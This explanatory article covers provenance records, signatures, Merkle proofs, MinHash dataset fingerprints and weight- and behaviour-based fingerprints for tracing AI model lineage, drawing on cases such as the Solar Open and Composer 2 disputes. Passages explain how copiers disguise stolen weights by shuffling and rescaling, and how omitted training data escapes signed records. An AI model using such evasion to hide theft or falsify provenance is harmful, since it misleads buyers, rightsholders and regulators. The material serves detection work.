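# Provenance records and fingerprints of AI training data and models, and who may see them

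## What provenance records and fingerprints are, and why access to them is disputed

A provenance record of an AI model or dataset is a statement of where it came from and what its makers did to it. A fingerprint is a trait computed from the model or dataset itself and used as evidence of its identity or descent. People use both to investigate questions such as whether a company really trained the model it sells, whether a newspaper's archive went into the training data, and which model a paid service runs. The developer holds most of the information needed to answer these questions and often has reasons to keep it private.

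### The Solar Open dispute

On 30 December 2025 the South Korean company Upstage released Solar Open 100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training). Upstage had built it for a government programme to create home-grown models, which requires teams to train their models from scratch. The state is spending more than 200 billion won on the programme over five years, according to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026). On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had taken GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and only fine-tuned it (trained it a little further). According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his main evidence was that parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights were 96.8% similar. These weights are lists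 of scaling numbers that keep the values inside the network in a steady range.

Ko's figure is almost no evidence of copying. Ko used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights start training at about 1.0 and tend to stay near it, so any two such lists point in nearly the same direction. If two unrelated lists each scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18, their cosine similarity is roughly 1/(1 + 0.18²), or 0.97, which is Ko's number. Upstage replied that Meta's Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE also reach 99% on this measure. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing, and Dong-A Ilbo reports that it was near zero for Solar and GLM. Ko apologised on 3 January and conceded that cosine similarity of LayerNorm values cannot by itself show that two models share weights, according to SBS's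 *'업스테이지 도용 주장' 사이오닉AI 사과…"검증 엄밀하지 못해"*.

Upstage's rebuttal also had a flaw. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, noted that the LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996% is completely different. A LayerNorm comparison can't support that conclusion because it doesn't test the other weights.

Different parties need different evidence to settle such a case. Ko needed a comparison of the large weight matrices, with unrelated models as controls, and anyone could have run one because both companies had published their weights. In *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*, Sim quotes the statistician Lim Sung-bin of Korea University, who suggested looking at the variance of the parameters and their absolute differences, and said that extreme values in matching positions would be grounds for suspicion. Upstage needed Ko's method in enough detail to try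 it on models that nobody suspected.

The ministry paying for the model had a harder question to answer, because "from scratch" is a claim about how the model was made. Upstage takes the phrase to mean that training began from random weights, and it allows borrowed architecture and borrowed code for running the model. To check that, an official would want to see the starting weights, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the log of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Kim showed checkpoints and training logs on 2 January to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online, Digital Today reports. This evidence was persuasive, but it came from Upstage, and showing a loss curve on a screen doesn't prove that it came from training the model the public downloaded. Anyone worried about distillation, the practice of training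 one model on another's outputs, would have to see the training data too. ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* reports a warning that distillation and synthetic data can make two models' statistical patterns overlap.

### What a training run leaves behind

A training artifact is anything that a training run uses or produces: datasets, code, checkpoints, logs and final weights. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue a wider range of traces that an AI system can leave, including contracts, payments and network traffic. Their catalogue for investigators, the Forensic AI Life Cycle, has seven stages, four of which directly concern how a model was made. The right-hand column gives one question from each of these four stages and their judgment of whether forensic science can already answer it.

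| Stage | Traces it can leave | Example question, and state of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and quality assurance | Policies, licences, design documents, audit and test results, backups, version history | Who is accountable? Established methods suffice |
| Data acquisition | Raw data, inspection results, server access logs, network traces, negotiations, payments, any system that generated data | Where did the data come from? Established methods suffice |
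| Data preparation | Partly and fully prepared data, processing pipelines, traces of labelling teams, inputs for data augmentation | How did someone change the data? Mostly a matter of adapting existing methods |
| Model development | Base model, checkpoints, final weights, training parameters and metrics, model code, framework, deliberate markings, hardware contracts and usage logs | Is the model stolen? New methods needed |

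The other three stages cover building the model into software, deploying it and using it. When the weights are inaccessible, billing and usage logs from these stages may be the only evidence left.

Staeves and colleagues conclude from the pattern in the right-hand column that an investigator should usually begin with the ordinary paperwork and examine the model itself only as a last resort. In a theft case, the investigator has to go through the catalogue twice, once for each model. The artifacts may also be held by several parties (a data broker, a labelling contractor, a company that rents out servers), sometimes in different jurisdictions. The catalogue is based on existing literature, and its makers tested it on only one investigation, of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. It is a good checklist, but it may not be complete for a large language model.

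### Claims and evidence

Some of these artifacts are provenance records or contain them. Examples include a dataset's source list and a sentence in a launch announcement about who trained the model. Three more terms describe ways to make such statements more precise.

A digest is the short, fixed-length string that a cryptographic hash function produces from a file of any size. Changing any bit of the file changes the digest unpredictably, so two people who compute the same digest can be confident that they hold the same file. But changing a single weight in a model with 100 billion of them also produces an unrelated digest, so digests can't show that an altered model was copied from the original.

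An attestation is a digitally signed statement about an artifact, identified by its digest. If Upstage had signed a statement that it trained the file with a given digest from random weights, it could not later have swapped the file unnoticed and would have had a hard time disowning the statement, though the statement could still have been false.

A model's lineage is the chain of models from which its trained weights derive. A short one came to light in March 2026, after the American company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, as its own. Within hours, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer found an internal identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in the service's responses. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the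 total training compute. Moonshot said that the use was authorised. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

A record is a claim, so it is only as reliable as its maker is honest and careful. Cursor, for example, left Kimi out of its announcement without stating anything false about it. A fingerprint doesn't depend on the developer's word, but a match is evidence that models are related only to the extent that it is more common among related models than unrelated ones. Ko's LayerNorm match appeared in both, so it was not evidence of a relationship. An identifier containing another company's product name is much stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because a developer could leave an old label in place after replacing the model behind it. Cursor's admission settled the matter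 in this case.

### How a test goes wrong

A false positive is a match where no relation exists, or an alarm about an honest party. A false negative is a real relation or deception that the test misses. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on whether coding services run the model they advertise, measured both. In one experiment, it tried several tests on 36 services that honestly advertised GPT-6.1 Sol and, for most tests, 42 that advertised it but had substituted another model. A test called LLMmap flagged 7 of the 36 honest services, a false-positive rate of 19.4%, while another, KBF, flagged none. With a threshold strict enough to keep false positives to 1%, KBF missed 6 of the 42 substitutes, a false-negative rate of about 14%.

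Because the sample is small, zero alarms in 36 is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 9.7%, according to the 95% interval in *CertClaim*. A badly chosen threshold can also cause false positives. A test called MET gave every substitute a more suspicious score than every honest service, but still flagged 4 honest services because its threshold was in the wrong place.

A p-value is the probability that an honest party would get a score at least as suspicious as the one observed. If a new service looks more suspicious than all of the 36 honest services, its p-value is 1/37, or about 0.027, because the new service counts as the thirty-seventh. With only 36 references, no score can produce a lower p-value, however extreme it is.

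A p-value of 0.027 means that an honest service would produce a result at least this extreme 2.7% of the time, not that the service is 97.3% likely to be guilty. Suppose that 10 services in 1,000 cheat and an auditor flags every service with a p-value that low. The auditor will flag about 27 of the 990 honest services and at most 10 cheats, so most of the accused will be innocent. The test also needs the right baseline. Ko took his from comparisons between different layers of the same model, but he needed comparisons of the same layer in unrelated models.

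### Who wants to see, and who would rather not show

Governments want provenance information for several reasons. South Korea wanted it because it was paying for a domestic model. China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI pass their users' prompts to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, according to a report summarised by Dellinger (2026) in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*. Faisal (2026) writes in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that two committees of the US House of Representatives spent months looking into the spread of Chinese models through American companies, and that Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out. Safety is another reason. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors,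 calls for tools to trace the origin of harmful models whose weights are already in circulation.

Rightsholders want to know whether a developer trained on their work. For example, Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’* reports that Reddit has sued Anthropic, alleging that it scraped more than 100,000 posts and comments. Buyers want to know what they are paying for, and what weaknesses their model may have inherited from an earlier model it was built from. Criminal investigators want to connect a system to the people behind it.

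Rival developers are currently the most vocal party, and the most self-interested. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, and that OpenAI had made similar allegations earlier that month. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) describes an accusation in the other direction, by the Chinese robotics startup JoyIn, that OpenAI distilled its systems. Critics add that the American labs trained on scraped material without paying for it, a point Tangermann stresses in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*. Outsiders to a distillation dispute normally see neither the accuser's query logs nor the accused developer's training data.

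The case for withholding these records is partly commercial. A loss curve lets a competitor estimate how stable and fast the training was and how good the data were, which is why companies normally keep such curves private and why Dong-A Ilbo calls Upstage's decision to show its own exceptional. Withholding can also protect privacy, because companies train on data collected from users, and a record detailed enough to trace every item could expose the people in it. There are security risks too. Knowing a model's ancestry helps buyers look for inherited flaws, but it helps attackers do the same, and a thief who knows exactly how a fingerprint test works can try to train the fingerprint away. With cases such as *New York Times v. OpenAI/Microsoft* in the courts, a complete list of sources would also spare the next plaintiff much of the work of proving a claim. Disclosure laws override only some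 of these objections. Withholding a log can protect both a user's privacy and a company's legal position, so an outsider can't easily tell which is the real reason.

### The attribution contest and the nuclear comparison

*Matching Pairs* (2023) formally defines the problem of tracing fine-tuned models to their base models without the developer's help. Given a set F of fine-tuned models and a set B of base models, the task is to find the function that maps each model in F to its parent in B. The paper assumes that every fine-tuned model has a parent in B and that an outsider can only send the model prompts and read the replies.

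An earlier public contest did not assume that every model's parent was among the candidates. In August and September 2022 MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and several partners gave entrants 12 anonymous fine-tuned models and 11 candidate parents, and warned them that some models might have no parent on the list. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of the 13 teams matched 7 of the 12 models correctly and three more teams matched 6. Blind guessing would have got about one right. Results varied by model. Nine teams traced a model that wrote computer code, but none identified GPT-2 as the parent of a model fine-tuned on medical papers. One model had no parent on the list, and only one team recognised this.

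The top three teams matched the fine-tuned models to their base models by hand. They asked the models about the current president or COVID-19 to date their training data, tried prompts in Chinese and Indic languages, and compared the replies with the published documentation of the base models. Two entrants noticed that certain models were slow to load and guessed that these came from the largest base models. Dhanani and Rafi (2022), who came fourth, automated the comparison in *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models*, assuming that a fine-tuned model and its base share a vocabulary. Merkhofer and colleagues concluded that the manual methods established no fingerprint that could identify a stolen model without a short list of candidates to eliminate. Most of the winners' clues would have been useless without provenance records, in this case public descriptions of what each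 base model had trained on.

Chaudhari, who founded the contest, calls its approach "akin to nuclear forensics", in which laboratories try to establish the origin of nuclear material found outside official control. In both fields, an investigator starts with an unlabelled object, often without its maker's cooperation, and needs known samples to compare it with. The contest's entrants could download these samples from a public website, but governments restrict much of the reference data on nuclear material.

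## How signed records and dataset fingerprints tie a model to its inputs

The documentation that helped the attribution contest's entrants was ordinary text, which a publisher can rewrite at any time. A page that names a dataset also doesn't identify the exact files used in training. Digests and digital signatures solve both problems, but they can't make a description true. A developer can leave out a dataset and still produce a record that passes every check.

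### Making and checking a record

A developer who trains a model on a large dataset split into eight files, called shards, runs a hash function such as SHA-256 over each shard, the training code, the configuration file and, once training ends, the output weights. This produces a digest for each file. The weights of a large model usually fill many files, so the developer lists every file with its digest in a manifest, and can hash the manifest to get one root digest for the whole model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing the manifest instead of each file. If each file were signed, a buyer would have to collect and check many signatures.

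Next the developer writes down what the digests refer to. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, distinguish training claims, about how the developer made the model, from release claims, about how to use it safely. They list six training claims:

| Training claim | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | Names, versions or digests of datasets, and the rules for sampling from them |
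| Code lineage | Training scripts, configuration, exact code versions |
| Dependencies and environment | Library versions, digest of the software image that the training ran in |
| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, random seeds |
| Compute context | Type of chip, versions of drivers and tools |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, checksum of the training logs, digests of the outputs |

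The six release claims cover the model's name and digest, its file format, any bundled custom code, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs to run. File format matters because some formats can execute hidden code when a user loads the model. Neither list has a separate entry for the starting weights, a serious gap for a dispute like the one over Solar Open.

To sign the claims, the developer feeds them and a secret key into an algorithm that outputs a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone who holds the secret key can produce it. Keys can leak, so Sigstore, the open signing system that Tan and colleagues chose, uses short-lived certificates tied to the signer's online identity and logs what people have signed.

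The attestation binds the claims to the model by including the model's digest alongside them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the resulting package as three layers. The innermost layer is a statement containing the files' digests, in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of software production. An envelope around the statement carries the digital signature, and a bundle around the envelope holds the certificate or public key for checking the signature.

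A buyer first checks that the signature is valid and comes from an identity the buyer trusts. The buyer then extracts the manifest, recomputes the digests of the downloaded files and compares each with the digest in the manifest. In CoSAI's procedure, a single mismatch makes the whole check fail. The buyer can check the weights this way because they have the files, but they can't check the digests of the eight shards unless someone gives them the shards.

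Tan and colleagues propose automating the buyer's decision with a gate that admits, quarantines or blocks each model. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signer's identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. They describe how they plan to evaluate the gate but have not yet reported any results.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype in which the training platform, not the developer, writes the record. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform trains the model in a fixed workflow, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record with its own key. Making the record took 0.39 seconds after a 13-second training job and 0.38 seconds after a 231-second one, or about 3% and less than 0.2% of the training time. The time barely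 changed because the platform hashes the files once, however long the training lasts.

Those were small jobs on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Larger models take longer to hash. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate, Solar Open's 100 billion parameters would take about 27 minutes. That adds little to weeks of training, but it would be a nuisance for a buyer who wants to check the model every time it loads. Gan and Ghodsi made model checks up to 269 times faster by moving the hashing onto the graphics processor.

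CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered version.

### Proving that one shard belongs without showing the rest

A developer could put all eight shard digests in the record, but a real dataset can have millions of files. A Merkle tree condenses the digests into one and still lets the developer prove facts about individual shards. Here, h1 to h8 are the shard digests, and H(a, b) is the digest of a and b joined together.

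| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Shards | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8) |
| Halves | h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | R = H(h1234, h5678) |

The developer puts only R in the signed record. Suppose that an auditor later wants to know whether shard 3 belonged to the dataset. The developer hands over shard 3 and three sibling digests: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then

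1. hashes the shard to get h3,
2. computes H(h3, h4) to get h34,
3. computes H(h12, h34) to get h1234,
4. computes H(h1234, h5678) and compares the result with R.

If the digests match, shard 3 was one of the eight that the developer hashed, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing the other seven. To fake a match, the developer would need to find different inputs that produce the same digest, which nobody knows how to do for a sound hash function. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one sibling digest to the proof, so a dataset of a million shards needs 20. Replacing one of the eight shards changes only four digests.

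The other shards stay hidden only if nobody can guess them. The auditor now holds h4, the digest of shard 4, and if that shard is a file from a public dataset, the auditor can download the file, hash it and see that the digests match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to each shard before hashing and reveal the number only for shards it chooses to open. The digest then works as a cryptographic commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that a commitment must be hiding (it reveals nothing about the content) and binding (nobody can later open it to different content). Training claims need the same precaution. Tan and colleagues suggest recording the compute context only as a hash, but there are so few plausible chips and driver versions that a competitor could try them all.

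A published commitment also shows that the data existed by the date of publication. If Upstage had published a root digest of its training data and checkpoints before anyone accused it, the audience on 2 January could have checked that the files they were shown predated the accusation. A developer can also use a commitment in a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about the data without revealing it.

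A proof of this kind can show that a shard is in the dataset, but not that something is absent. A newspaper that wants to confirm its archive was not used would need to inspect every shard or find another method.

### Estimating how much two datasets overlap

If two teams download the same collection of a million images a month apart, and ten images disappear from the web in between, the two datasets will be nearly identical but their root digests will be unrelated.

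The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, J, the number of items in both datasets divided by the number in at least one. If two datasets have 900 items each and share 800, together they contain 1,000 different items, and J is 0.8. Computing J directly requires both datasets, or at least their full lists of digests, but MinHash can estimate it from short summaries.

A dataset's summary is the smallest value that a hash function produces from any of its items. If two datasets are summarized with the same function, their summaries match only when both datasets contain the item with the smallest value overall. With a good hash function, each distinct item across the two datasets is equally likely to be that item, so the probability of a match is J, the fraction of those items that appear in both.

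A single comparison gives only a yes or a no, so the method repeats it with many hash functions and uses the share of matches as the estimate. With k functions and a true overlap of J, the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k). For an overlap of 0.8 and 400 hash values, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02. About 320 of the 400 values should match, and about 95% of estimates will fall between 0.76 and 0.84. Halving the standard error requires four times as many hash values.

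*Datasig* presents a prototype from the security company Trail of Bits that fingerprints datasets. The tool hashes every item in a dataset and then makes a MinHash fingerprint of 400 values. Someone else can then compare two fingerprints to estimate how much the datasets overlap, without access to either dataset. Trail of Bits tested the tool on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The training set and half of itself have a true overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 50%, and the tool estimated 52.5%. For the test set and the full collection, it estimated 13%, compared with a true overlap of 14.28%. Both errors are within one standard error. The tool correctly estimated zero for the training and test sets, which share no images. The company gives the expected error as 5%, which is two standard errors at a true overlap of 50%, where the uncertainty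 is greatest.

MNIST is an easy case because the copies are exact. Datasig hashes each item exactly before it applies MinHash, so it recognises a dataset that has lost or gained items, but not one whose items have changed slightly. Altering one pixel in every image would reduce the estimated overlap to zero. For text, developers can detect slightly changed copies by also applying MinHash within each document, to short overlapping runs of words, and treating documents with a high overlap as copies.

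MinHash is also bad at finding a small dataset inside a large one. If a newspaper's archive of a million articles is in a training set of a billion documents, J is 0.001, and the expected number of matches among 400 values is 0.4. About two times in three, the fingerprints will have no matching values, the same result as if the archive were not in the training set. The newspaper would do better to ask for Merkle proofs of particular articles. MinHash is suited to comparing whole datasets, for instance to check whether two models had largely the same training data and so may have the same flaws.

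A fingerprint like this comes from a dataset, not the model. It can show that two sets of files overlap, but anyone checking must still take the developer's word on whether the model was trained on those files.

### What the main formats record

Four competing formats can hold this information, though they overlap only partly. Two of them, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as formats for software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a program's components. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity designed C2PA credentials to record the origin of photographs and video. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the narrowest of the four. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the OMS software in April 2025, for models of any format and size.

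| Format | What it records | Signing |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX | Model name, version, licence, datasets, hyperparameters, limitations, links to code and papers | Signature can sit inside the file |
| SPDX | Software components, licences and checksums; fields for AI since version 3.0 | None in version 2.3, so the publisher has to add a signature separately |
| C2PA credentials | Type of model, file digests, and "ingredients" such as training data, base model and earlier checkpoints | Part of the format |
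| OMS | The digest of every file in the model, with room for further claims | The format's main purpose, in a separate file |

C2PA has the clearest way to record a model's lineage. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* says that a fine-tuned model's credential should list two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each checkpoint's credential can also list the previous checkpoint and its data, so a reader can follow the chain back. An OMS signature, by contrast, does not have to include information about training data. A developer can combine formats, for example by listing the datasets in a CycloneDX file and signing that file together with the weights.

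Governments have started to specify what such a record should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials, sorted into seven clusters. They include a digest of the model and, separately, its lineage, including any models used for distillation. If Cursor had followed this guidance for Composer 2, the record would have listed Kimi K2.5. But the elements are voluntary, and lineage is not a separate field. It is part of the model's description, along with capabilities and limitations, where a careless reader would accept a vague sentence.

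### How widely developers use them

The best evidence of routine signing comes from a single company, NVIDIA. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, and that customers can check the signatures with a free program. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. Balan and colleagues note that several camera manufacturers and image generators attach C2PA credentials to pictures, but this doesn't show that anyone attaches them to training data.

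*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the largest such measurement, found that publishers provide little of the information needed to fill in a bill of materials. It covered the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and used a tool that builds a CycloneDX file from whatever the publisher has written. Every file had all the fields that CycloneDX requires, but the average completeness score was 54.3 on the tool's scale of 0 to 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39% of the files had any information about datasets. Nearly all had a description of the model, but in all except 211 cases it was a placeholder.

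The researchers, not the publishers, produced these files, so the study measures how well developers document their models rather than how many of them publish bills of materials. The tool may also have caused some of the worst figures. None of the 97,940 files had anything in the field for intended use, although this is a standard heading in model documentation, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The figure for datasets is more credible, but it probably overstates how well provenance is recorded, because a dataset's name is enough to fill the field.

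Vandendriessche and colleagues also describe adoption of the AI versions of SPDX and CycloneDX as limited, and blame immature tools and the work of keeping records up to date. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the standards for recording where data came from as unfinished in 2025.

### Copies that the signature doesn't cover

Even when a developer signs a model, many people run a version with a different digest. Models are often too large for an ordinary computer until they are quantized, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16. Quantizing creates a new file, and usually a third party does it. That party can sign the new file, but the signature would only prove who issued it, and a dishonest issuer could sign a file that contains a hidden backdoor.

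Tying the copy to the original requires repeating the conversion and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether outsiders can do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and excluded two that contained no model file. None of the remaining 198 recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings of the conversion program. This was inevitable, because GGUF has no field for it. Only 19 named the program's version. None of the 198 therefore met the strict standard that a publisher must record everything needed to remake the file bit for bit.

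Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model's page, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven of the eight on a standard PC processor, and five on an ARM processor, after adding two missing details: how many bits the publisher had used for each part of the model, and whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The rounding difference is enough to change the stored weights, but one compiler setting removes it on the machines they tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

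Another input could not be recomputed exactly. Quantizers often use an importance matrix, a set of statistics about which weights matter most, computed by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and model, none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly, though the typical difference was about 0.005%. Quantizing the model with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself and put its digest in the record.

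Even so, outsiders can check this part of a model's history most easily, because the conversion is short and involves almost no randomness. Repeating a whole training run to check its record is far harder.

### False and incomplete records

A valid digital signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group claims only this much for the signature on a bill of materials. CoSAI makes the limit explicit by ending every claim with "as attested by identity A". If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is for the buyer to trust A less in future. That may deter a company like NVIDIA, which has a reputation to lose and many models to sell, but it is little use against an unknown publisher or when nobody discovers that the claim is false.

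Omission is the hardest case because a missing shard leaves no trace in the record, whereas an auditor can inspect a shard that is listed but falsely described. Suppose the developer trained on nine shards, the ninth of which contains pirated books, but builds the Merkle tree from the other eight and signs the root. The signature is valid, each of the eight shards passes its Merkle proof, and the digest of the weights is correct because the developer computed it from the real weights. Only the developer's statement, not any calculation, connects those weights to eight shards instead of nine.

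One response is to have a platform create the record instead of the developer. On AIBoMGen, an engineer can't secretly add a ninth shard, because the platform does the training and hashes everything it receives. But engineers can't run their own code on it, and the prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks. Its guarantee also starts only at the upload, so an engineer could train a model on pirated books elsewhere and submit it as the base model, and the platform would record its digest but not its history. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the record covers only the training step, and that a dataset in the right format passes even if someone has poisoned it.

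Special hardware can play the same role with fewer restrictions. AICert, one of the systems that Vandendriessche and colleagues review, uses a security chip to tie the training settings, the dataset digests and the output weights into one proof. The buyer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that such systems depend on particular hardware, and that the protected areas of Intel's chips have a history of leaking information. The hardware also can't verify anything that happened before the data reached it. Balan and colleagues say that current pipelines can't fully verify the stage at which developers turn raw material into a training set. A developer who wants to hide a source can do so at that stage. Balan and colleagues also knew of no system in 2025 that covered the whole path from raw data to a model's answers.

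An investigator who suspects an omission therefore has to look outside the record, at server logs, payments to data suppliers or the model's behaviour. If a log or a former employee reveals the ninth shard, the signature becomes useful again, because the signed list of eight is evidence of what the developer claimed.

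## How fingerprints show that one model descends from another

When a provenance record is missing or doubtful, investigators can compare a suspect model with its possible parent. They can compare the weights if they have both weight files, or the replies if they can only send prompts to the suspect model. A developer who plans ahead can also train secret replies into a model before release, then look for them in other companies' products. Each method produces a similarity score, but other causes of a high score, such as shared training data, are hard to rule out.

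### Traits of the weights

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing several large matrices of weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) computes two fingerprints from these matrices without running the model or using any data. Both use the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions.

They call the coarser fingerprint Trace. To compare two models with it, an investigator has to

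1. take each of seven matrices in each layer, add up the squares of its singular values and take the square root (this equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it is quick to compute),
2. list the results by layer, so that a model with 32 layers gives seven lists of 32 numbers,
3. compute the Pearson correlation between each list and its counterpart from the other model, stretching the shorter list if the models differ in depth, and average the seven correlations.

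Trace avoids both of Ko's errors in the Solar Open dispute because it uses the large matrices instead of the LayerNorm weights, and Pearson correlation instead of cosine similarity.

The experiments covered more than 110 pairs of models. Pairs built on the same base model scored close to 1, pairs from one series but of different sizes scored lower, and independently trained pairs scored lowest. Some related models don't fit these categories. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba's models with different architectures and training data, averaged 0.479, between the averages for independent pairs and pairs from one series.

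Trace can't show how much someone has changed a model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.997 against Meta's chat version and 0.998 against a copy lightly fine-tuned on Alpaca, a small public dataset. To measure the amount of change, Chen and colleagues use a finer score, subspace alignment. It takes the 256 strongest directions of each matrix and measures the angles between the two models' sets of directions, keeping only the worst-aligned directions and layers. A score of 1 means that the directions coincide. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of Alpaca gave 0.976, fine-tuning it on the whole dataset gave 0.889, and Meta's chat version scored 0.814. The two models must have matrices of the same size. A low score doesn't mean that they are unrelated, since Qwen3-4B and its reasoning version scored 0.184, though their Trace score was 0.999.

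A copier can also disguise stolen weights without changing what the model does. The neurons within a layer have no natural order, so the copier can shuffle them and rearrange the next matrix to match. In some pairs of matrices, the copier can double the weights in one and halve them in the other. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured how much these disguises weaken fingerprints using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. One comparison of raw weights fell to 0.5 after shuffling and to 0 after strong rescaling, which means every unrelated pair scored higher than every related one.

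The remedy is to fingerprint products of matrices, because a product stays the same when one matrix is doubled and its partner is halved. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) builds a fingerprint called GhostSpec from the singular values of two such products per layer. The fingerprint in *Training Leaves Traces*, which also uses products, kept an AUC of 1 under every disguise tested. Trace withstands shuffling, which doesn't affect a sum of squares, but rescaling different layers by different factors would change its score.

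Changing a model's architecture can also make its descent harder to detect. Upstage built an earlier model, Solar 10.7B, from the weights of Mistral-7B, increasing the number of layers from 32 to 48. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a standard similarity measure, failed to identify the two models' common origin, while the paper's own fingerprint succeeded.

Distillation is even harder to trace, because a model trained only on another model's answers may not contain any of that model's weights. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) rates weight fingerprints as typically weak against distillation and against merging, which blends the weights of several models. Comparing weights therefore could not settle a distillation dispute like Anthropic's with DeepSeek.

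### Traits of behaviour

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives every model the same 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is". For each prompt, it records the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model ranks as most likely to come next. The similarity of two models is the Jaccard index of their lists, averaged over the prompts. For example, two lists that share 10 tokens contain 30 different tokens in total, so their index is 10/30, or 0.33.

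Some tokens are common whatever the prompt, so Wu and colleagues also compare lists from mismatched prompts and subtract that overlap to correct the score. Their main version uses rankings from a layer near the end of the model, which requires access to the weights. A version that uses only the top five tokens of the final output works almost as well, with an AUC of 0.87 for recognising models from the same group. An outsider could use this version on any service that reveals those tokens.

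They calibrated the method on 32 open models whose relationships were documented:

| Relationship | Pairs | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Models of different sizes from one group | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations by one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

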